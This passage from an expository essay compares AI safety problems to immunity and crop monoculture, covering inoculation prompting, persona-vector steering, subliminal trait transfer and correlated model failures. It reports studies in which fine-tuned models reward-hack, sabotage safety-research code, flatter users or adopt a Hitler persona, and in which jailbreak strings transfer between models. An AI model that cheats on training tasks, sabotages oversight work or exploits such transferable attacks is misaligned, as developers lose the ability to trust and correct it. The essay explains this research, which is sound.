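3. Discard every candidate that matches a self string, meaning that the two agree in at least r neighbouring positions. Keep the rest.
4. Go on comparing the files with the detectors. A match shows that something has changed.

The method needs no examples of viruses, but it can need a huge number of candidates. Two random strings of l bits match with a probability of about

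P ≈ 2^(−r) · [(l − r)/2 + 1]

For l = 32 and r = 8, P is about 0.05, so 44 detectors are enough to catch a random changed string 90% of the time. A candidate survives comparison with N random self strings with probability (1 − P)^N, so finding 44 detectors takes about 44/(1 − P)^N candidates, or about 8,100 for 100 self strings and 1.5 million for 200. In 1996 Patrik D'haeseleer, Forrest and Paul Helman published much faster ways to build the detectors.

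Forrest and others later applied the idea to network traffic, and other algorithms imitated how antibody-producing cells multiply and mutate. Artificial immune systems became a research field with its own conference. In 2005, however, Thomas Stibor and colleagues found that negative selection was worse than ordinary statistical methods at spotting abnormal network traffic. Researchers still publish papers on artificial immune systems, but most anomaly detectors now learn a description of the normal data directly.

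One reason is that random detectors have to cover everything that isn't normal. A T cell only has to recognise a short fragment of protein, and the body has an enormous number of them searching at once. But a colour picture can consist of 150,000 numbers, and almost every combination of them looks like static. Detectors scattered at random among these combinations would almost never land near a picture that an attacker might use.

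### False alarms and autoimmune disease

In type 1 diabetes, T cells destroy the pancreatic cells that make insulin. Autoimmune diseases like this are the usual biological analogy for false alarms, a serious problem for any detector of rare events.

Suppose that one input in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter flags 99% of harmful inputs and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million inputs, the results would be:

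| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 |

By Bayes' rule,

P(harmful | flagged) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

Only about 1% of the alarms are real, although the filter classifies about 99% of inputs correctly. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 1999 about systems that detect computer intruders.

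A second check helps for much the same reason that a T cell's second signal does. If another filter with the same error rates examines only the 10,098 flagged inputs, and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's, it will flag about 98 of the harmful inputs and 100 of the harmless ones. About half of the remaining alarms are then real.

Blocking a user's harmless question is more like an allergy than an autoimmune disease, because the question comes from outside the system, as pollen does. Autoimmune disease can also persist because the cells responsible multiply, but a filter's mistakes don't multiply unless developers retrain it on its own decisions.

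In *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness* (Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki, 2025), the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the training data for a network that reads handwritten digits, then used a confidence threshold to quarantine suspicious examples. "Overly aggressive" filtering quarantined the poisoned data perfectly but could make the network perform worse. The researchers compare this to an immune system's need to balance vigilance against the protection of resources. Autoimmune disease is one way that balance can fail. But perfect quarantine proves little by itself, since a filter that rejected every example would achieve it too. The filter must also be judged by how many good examples it discards. An over-strict filter deprives the network of useful data without attacking any part of it, so a better comparison than autoimmune disease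 may be a person who avoids nourishing food because they wrongly fear an allergy.

### What a vaccine does

A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened or killed microbe, or to part of one. The immune cells whose receptors bind to it multiply, and some survive for years as memory cells. If the real microbe later infects the body, these cells respond faster and more strongly than the body would have without the vaccine.

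Adversarial training is the nearest equivalent in AI to vaccination, because the network trains on attacks and then resists similar ones. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R²AI*, propose doing this throughout a system's life, as people build immunity through repeated exposure to microbes. Developers would keep attacking the system in simulation and train it on whatever succeeded. After a serious failure, they would halt the system, redefine its safety limits and build a newly verified version that accounts for the new threat. The paper does not test this proposal experimentally. It also notes that biological systems can tolerate individual failures, while a single catastrophic failure of an advanced AI system might be irreversible.

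Two other methods have borrowed the language of vaccination, but they work differently.

### Inoculation prompting

Fine-tuning often teaches a model more than its developers intended. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice. In inoculation prompting, developers try to prevent this by adding to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaving it out when people use the model.

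In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this on a harmless case. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, a model trained on these answers picks up both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

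They then fine-tuned models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another reward hacking, and the third only odd tastes in art, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the broader misalignment, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. In the tests on insecure code, a similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect.

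Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In a toy model of how this could work, a trait appears with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = b without the instruction and z = b + c with it. At first b is −4, so the trait appears in about 2% of answers without the instruction. Training stops when z reaches 3 and the trait appears in 95% of the training answers. If every training example includes the instruction, gradient descent raises b and c equally.

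| Instruction during training | c at the start | b after training | Trait without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 | 95% |
| Unrelated to the trait | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Asks for the trait | 6 | −3.5 | 3% |

When the instruction already produces most of the trait, training barely changes b.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four kinds of flawed training data. In the first, every solution to a programming problem worked only for the test case in the prompt. In the second, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings. The third taught a model to agree with users, and the fourth taught it to write toxic replies. Suitable instructions reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four cases, mostly with little loss of the skill the data were meant to teach. With two of the four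 instructions tested on the programming problems, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though all its training solutions were cheats.

In general, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In one model, however, the instructions produced no cheating before training yet still worked, which doesn't fit the toy model so well. The wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced unwarranted agreement, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Developers also have to know which behaviour they want to prevent, since they must describe it.

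Both teams used supervised fine-tuning. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a test with reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. As their model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, this wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, although the model still cheated almost every time it could.

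In a separate experiment, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that inoculated models scored about the same on tests of misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers also used specially written documents to teach a model beforehand that cheating is compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief but still became misaligned.

Inoculated models may still behave badly under other conditions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on some answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When later questions used that format, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Of ten models inoculated with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven did so in at most 1% of answers. When the prompt included the instruction, the rate was close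 to 100%. It was also substantial with some prompts that only resembled the instruction, and even with one that said the opposite.

In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, as happens in reinforcement learning. With the inoculation prompt present, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when it was trained on another model's answers. This gives some reason to expect milder side effects in Anthropic's setting, but the same change didn't help every model.

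A vaccinated person has cells that recognise the microbe and attack it. Inoculation prompting gives a model no comparable defence. It limits what the model learns from one set of bad examples, and there is no obvious reason the model would resist the same examples if someone trained it on them again without the inoculation prompt. Wichers and colleagues even found that two of their six inoculated models were more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour when asked for it.

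### Preventative steering

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues published a related method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Anthropic compared the method to a vaccine. It works on a model's activations, the numbers that its units output while it processes text. Chen and colleagues averaged the activations for answers that showed a trait, such as flattery, and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. The result, v, is the persona vector for that trait.

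In preventative steering, developers add this vector to the activations h at one layer during fine-tuning,

h ← h + αv

where α sets the strength, and remove it afterwards. Suppose the training data call for a trait level of 10 and the model starts at 0. Without steering, changes to the weights have to supply all 10. If the vector supplies 8, the weights need to supply only 2, and that is all that remains once the vector is gone. Chen and colleagues reported that this limited unwanted traits with little loss of general ability.

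Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, examined the side effects in three models. They fine-tuned the models on data that taught sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) or hallucination (making things up). This raised the traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the results with the strongest steering they tried (α = 3). Its last column gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test, for models trained on the hallucination data.

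| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Harmful requests that succeeded, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination affected refusals much more than hallucination, perhaps partly because the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and in Llama it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so they would not have revealed these effects. Each figure comes from a single training run. Stronger steering might have suppressed the traits further, since *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) got better results with a strength of 5 than with 1.

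Steroid drugs are a better comparison for preventative steering than vaccines are. Prednisone acts like the hormone cortisol, so when a person takes it for months, the adrenal glands make less cortisol and remain underactive for a while after treatment stops. Preventative steering similarly supplies a trait from outside so that training doesn't build it into the weights. The cortisol shortage is a dangerous side effect for the patient, whereas developers intend the model to end up with less of the trait.

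### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can acquire a trait from data that never mention it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it that it loved owls. They had it continue lists of numbers and removed any answer containing anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining answers and asked for its favourite animal. With GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, the share of answers naming owls rose from 12% to about 60%. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models (the models developers start from when fine-tuning).

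Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. Let a teacher and student both start with weights w₀, and let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output has then changed by about Jd, where J holds the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that trains to match the teacher's output takes the step

s = η JᵀJd

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

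d · s = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its slopes also differ, and the overlap can be negative. The proof applies only to a small step by a student that sees the teacher's full outputs.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an experiment with small networks that showed the effect clearly. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits but also had extra outputs that nobody trained. The student saw only random noise and learned to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs. Cloud and colleagues found that the student could then classify more than half of real digits correctly if it had started with the same weights as the teacher.

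The proof doesn't directly cover a teacher that got its trait from a prompt, because the prompt never changed the teacher's weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that such a prompt works largely by adding a single direction to the teacher's activations, much like a persona vector. When the researchers removed this direction while the teacher was writing numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait.

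Researchers still disagree about how reliable the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained every weight. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

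Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get transfer in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* when they trained every weight of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. The table shows how many students named the target animal with a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical size of their gain.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among these, in percentage points |
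|---|---|---|
| The whole base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial random weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect therefore doesn't strictly require a common starting point, but it is far stronger with one. The numbers were also more related to the trait than they looked. When the researchers replaced them with random numbers that preserved only the teacher's frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5–36% in another family of models.

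### Contagion or inheritance?

This is more like inheritance than contagion, even though the trait passes invisibly from one model to another. A virus copies itself and can spread without anyone's help, whereas a liking for owls reaches another model only when somebody trains that model on the first one's output. Developers decide how many students a teacher has, much as breeders decide how many offspring an animal has. The trait's dependence on relatedness also suggests inheritance, but that isn't decisive, since many microbes spread most easily between closely related hosts.

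Inheritance is therefore the better description, though it is unusual in two ways. The teacher and student are more like siblings than parent and child, because both come from the same base model. And a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt passes on something that was never in its weights, as if a man who dyed his hair had children with hair of that colour. Biologists call this the inheritance of acquired characteristics, and genes do not normally work this way.

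Developers who think of the problem as contagion might screen the data, but Cloud and colleagues found that traits transferred even after they had removed everything except numbers. Treating it as inheritance would instead lead developers to record which base model each model came from, and to choose a teacher with a different base model from the student's. Judging by the Pythia results, this would greatly reduce the transfer but not always prevent it. Inoculation may also help, since Tan and colleagues found early signs that their prompts reduce subliminal learning, but developers would have to know which trait to name.

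Testing the teacher for unwanted traits is not enough either. In another experiment by Tang, Anand and Paulo, teachers learned a preference for bears from documents that stated it at either the beginning or the end. The preference was about equally strong in both groups, but teachers trained on documents that stated it at the end passed on much more of it. Developers would therefore also need to know what the teacher was trained on.

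## Monoculture: many copies with the same weakness

Organisms that inherit the same weakness can all be harmed by the same disease. This is the main danger of monoculture, in which farmers grow one crop, often one variety, over a large area. The standard example is the American maize harvest of 1970.

Most of that maize was hybrid, which seed companies make by crossing two inbred lines. They have to stop the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves, and for decades they paid crews to pull off the tassels (the male flowers) by hand. In the 1960s many companies switched to plants that made no working pollen because they carried a variant called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, or cms-T. Cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, has a few genes of its own, which a maize plant inherits only from its seed parent. By 1970, 85–90% of American maize carried cms-T.

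A new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight was exceptionally damaging to these plants. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the loss at 15% of the crop, worth $1 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts it at about 16%, or $8 billion in today's money. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* gives a much higher figure of 25%.

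In a warning from the spring of 1970, quoted by AgWeb, the plant scientist Art Hooker noted that the hybrids differed genetically because companies used many different inbred lines. But most of the hybrids had the same cytoplasm. Researchers in Wisconsin had already found the weakness while studying another fungal disease, yellow leaf blight. They planted inbred lines that were identical except for their cytoplasm, and only those with cms-T were susceptible, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *History No. 2 Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn csm T Visual* (2025).

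Uniformity matters so much because disease spreads from plant to plant. Suppose an infected plant would infect five others on average if all its neighbours were susceptible. If only a share f of them are, it infects 5f. With f = 0.85, each infection causes 4.25 more, and a single infected plant leads to roughly 1.9 million new infections in the tenth round. With f = 0.15, each infection causes only 0.75 more, and the outbreak dies out.

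### From maize to Windows

Seven computer security specialists applied the farming comparison to Microsoft in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They noted that Windows had made up 94% of the operating systems sold to American consumers in 2002. A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, could therefore find the same flaws almost everywhere. Spare computers with the same flaw offer no protection. The specialists proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or in any critical industry. The trade association that published the report had campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly, though it stated that the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

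They underestimated how fast worms spread when they claimed that the 50% limit would remove the risk. An infected plant reaches a limited number of neighbours, whereas an infected computer can try thousands of addresses a second, so a worm can spread even if very few machines are vulnerable. David Moore and colleagues estimated that the Slammer worm of January 2003 infected at least 75,000 machines, a tiny fraction of those online, and reached 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A limit on market share would reduce how many machines a worm could infect but would not stop it from spreading.

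### When everyone uses the better algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without an attack or other shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

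If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it had made its own ranking, it would get its own first choice, unless the other firm had already hired that person. When the two rankings are equally accurate, the average benefit of an independent one is

E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the top two candidates in the second firm's own ranking, and σ₁ is the first firm's top candidate. The last factor is 1 if the firms' top candidates differ and 0 otherwise. The benefit is positive if, when they differ, the second firm's top candidate is still better on average than its second.

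In a numerical example, three candidates are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to either firm. The probability of a ranking is proportional to qᵈ, where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, so a smaller q means greater accuracy. The firms' own rankings have a q of 0.5, and the algorithm has a q of 0.46. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival ranks candidates itself | Rival uses the algorithm |
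|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks candidates itself | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.638 | 0.618 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each gets 0.618, compared with 0.621 when neither does. The first hire improves from 0.714 to 0.736, while the second falls from 0.527 to 0.500.

The loss here is only about half a percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%, and one with three firms in which the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In another standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm affects results only through its greater accuracy. Later work also suggests that the average harm is usually limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the harm can be no more than modest if firms choose freely whether to use the shared algorithm, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic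 Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it analyses. Firms can also adapt. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), results improve greatly when firms account for their rivals seeing the same scores, instead of all interviewing the same top candidates.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* also simulates firms that all use the same average of many independent estimates. That average keeps information that a single shared estimate would lack. The loss in average quality therefore comes from firms giving up independent information, not from their all using the same estimate.

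### Rejected by everyone

Even if average quality barely changes, a shared algorithm can shut some people out completely. Suppose that each of five employers rejects a certain kind of candidate with probability 0.3. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject a candidate is

0.3⁵ = 0.00243

or about 0.24%. If they all use the same algorithm, it is 30%. The average candidate gets 3.5 offers in both cases, but with the shared algorithm 70% of candidates get five offers and the rest get none.

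A person can accept only one job, so employers whose offers are declined will usually go further down their lists and hire some of the 30%. The calculation is more worrying for loans or first-round screening, where accepting one applicant need not take a place from another.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Real employers would probably use a variety of models, so the answer depends on how similar the models' errors are. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this similarity in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public sets of multiple-choice results, one from Stanford's Helm project (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one from the company Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions).

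| Results | Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer or with the same basic design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

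Random errors are a weak baseline, however, because models choose some wrong answers more often than others. If models that miss a question choose one wrong option 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, two models that both miss it will agree 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time, even if they have nothing else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair of models with a baseline estimated from the other models' answers. Mistakes in the answer key can also make accurate models seem to fail together, because they agree on the right answer and are marked wrong.

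*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. So on some questions nearly every model gave the same wrong answer, while on others their wrong answers differed.

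Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real CVs for real jobs, then used the ratings to simulate hiring. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. If all of them used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% may not all be errors. As earlier theory had predicted, sharing a model also helped successful applicants. When all firms used one model and each could hire only one person, those who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred.

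### Attacks that work on several models

Adversarial examples often work on models other than the one the attacker used. In the original paper, Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on different pictures. One would expect this if networks learn the same useful but fragile patterns.

In 2016 Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and Ian Goodfellow tested classifiers of handwritten digits that Amazon's and Google's online services had trained. They could see only the classifiers' answers, so they used 800 queries to train a substitute for each, then designed attacks on the substitute. These attacks fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89%. The substitutes had learned from the classifiers' answers, so the results don't show how well an attack transfers between unrelated models.

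Results for language models were more varied. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models, including Vicuna, to find strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-3.5 for most requests and on GPT-4 for about half, but on Claude 2 for only about 2%. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may be why the attacks worked better on OpenAI's models than on Claude 2. As with the maize, shared weakness depends on which parts the models have in common, and this may not be clear from who made them.

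### Similar answers to open questions

Models can also give similar responses to requests that have no wrong answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. By this measure, answers to the same request from two different models were 71% to 82% similar on average, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Two models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page, though both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

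Jiang and colleagues also report that randomly paired answers had a similarity of only 10–20%, but they acknowledge that this isn't a matched baseline. Two descriptions of the same phone case will be alike whoever writes them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the similarity to answers sharing a subject. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the effect is real. They dispute the claim that the answers about time formed two clusters, and found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

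In an experiment cited by Kim and colleagues, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

### Similar trades

If many investors act on similar predictions, they may all sell at once, and the falling price may force others to sell. This resembles a crop disease more than two models giving the same wrong answer do, because one failure helps cause the next. It can happen without modern AI. In August 2007, several quantitative funds, which trade by mathematical rules, lost heavily when funds with similar holdings sold them at the same time.

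Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, modelled how this might develop as more funds use AI. "Alpha" is the return an investor earns beyond the reward for taking risk. In the model, funds that use AI share part of the error in their predictions and compete for the same opportunities, so a profitable pattern loses half its value in

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

months. Here θ is the rate at which the pattern would fade anyway, and δ is the extra rate due to AI trading. With θ = 0.012 the half-life is 58 months, and with a δ of about 0.027 it falls to 18.

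In the paper's simulations, the similarity of institutional portfolios rose by 42% between 2013 and 2024, from 0.21 to 0.30. The increase was 58% among funds using AI and 19% among others. Meng and Chen adjusted the simulated portfolios to match general statistics from the holdings that large American investors must disclose, but they did not measure the increase in the holdings themselves. The model gives AI funds similar information, so we should expect their portfolios to converge. The half-life of 18 months isn't an independent prediction either, because Meng and Chen used that figure to calculate δ. They acknowledge that they have not shown that AI causes profitable patterns to fade faster.

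According to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), the Bank of England and other supervisors have identified correlated AI models as a possible threat to financial stability. Their concern is a reason to collect data on actual trades, but it is not evidence that the models have already made markets less stable.

### Does diversity help?

Mixing crop varieties can greatly reduce disease. In 2000 Youyong Zhu and colleagues reported a large trial in China in which farmers planted rice vulnerable to blast, a fungal disease, among resistant rice. Blast was 94% less severe on the vulnerable plants than in monoculture, because their resistant neighbours slowed the spread of the fungus.

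One AI model's failure usually doesn't spread to others, so users of a vulnerable model are no safer when other people choose a different one. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 1% chance that everyone is affected. If users divide equally among five models that fail independently, the chance that all five fail is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one fails is 4.9%. On average, 1% of users are affected in both cases. Diversity is therefore most valuable where a simultaneous failure would be much worse than several smaller ones, as in banking or emergency services.

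Buying models from different companies may not provide much diversity. After allowing for accuracy and other factors, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on Helm, and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. Different companies may train on much of the same text from the web, use similar methods and even train on output from the same older models.

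Adding a different model can also make a system worse if the new model is too inaccurate. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a company adds two others and takes a majority vote. If all errors are independent and the two new models are right 70% of the time, the vote is right 86.8% of the time. With two models at 80%, it is right 92.8% of the time. The new models have to be right more than 75% of the time for the vote to beat the original model alone.

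Real models don't fail independently, so voting is even less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

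Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation had a similar result. Firms made the best hires when they used the latest model from each company, although those models' ratings were more alike than the ratings from a random mix of models. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

How a company combines the models also matters. If any one of several filters can block a harmful request, adding a weak filter can't let more harmful requests through, though it will block more harmless ones. If the filters vote instead, a weak one can help outvote a good one.

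North Dakota State University's *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects* describes how maize seed companies turned to resistant plants, which yielded less and needed their tassels removed by hand again. The industry didn't solve its problem by mixing many kinds of cytoplasm. The epidemic lasted only one season, but farmers could not replace the plants already in their fields.

Uniformity also makes repair easier, because the same fix works everywhere. Software companies can repair every copy of a program within hours, and a company that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for all users at once. But a fix only protects the machines that receive it. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Slammer used six months before the worm appeared, and many owners had not installed it. Developers also have no control over downloaded copies of a model. Retraining a model against one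 attack may still leave it open to slight variations of that attack, as KataGo's developers discovered.

The update system can itself be a shared weakness. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Companies can limit such damage by updating a small share of machines first and checking that they still work, but this leaves most machines without the repair for a while.
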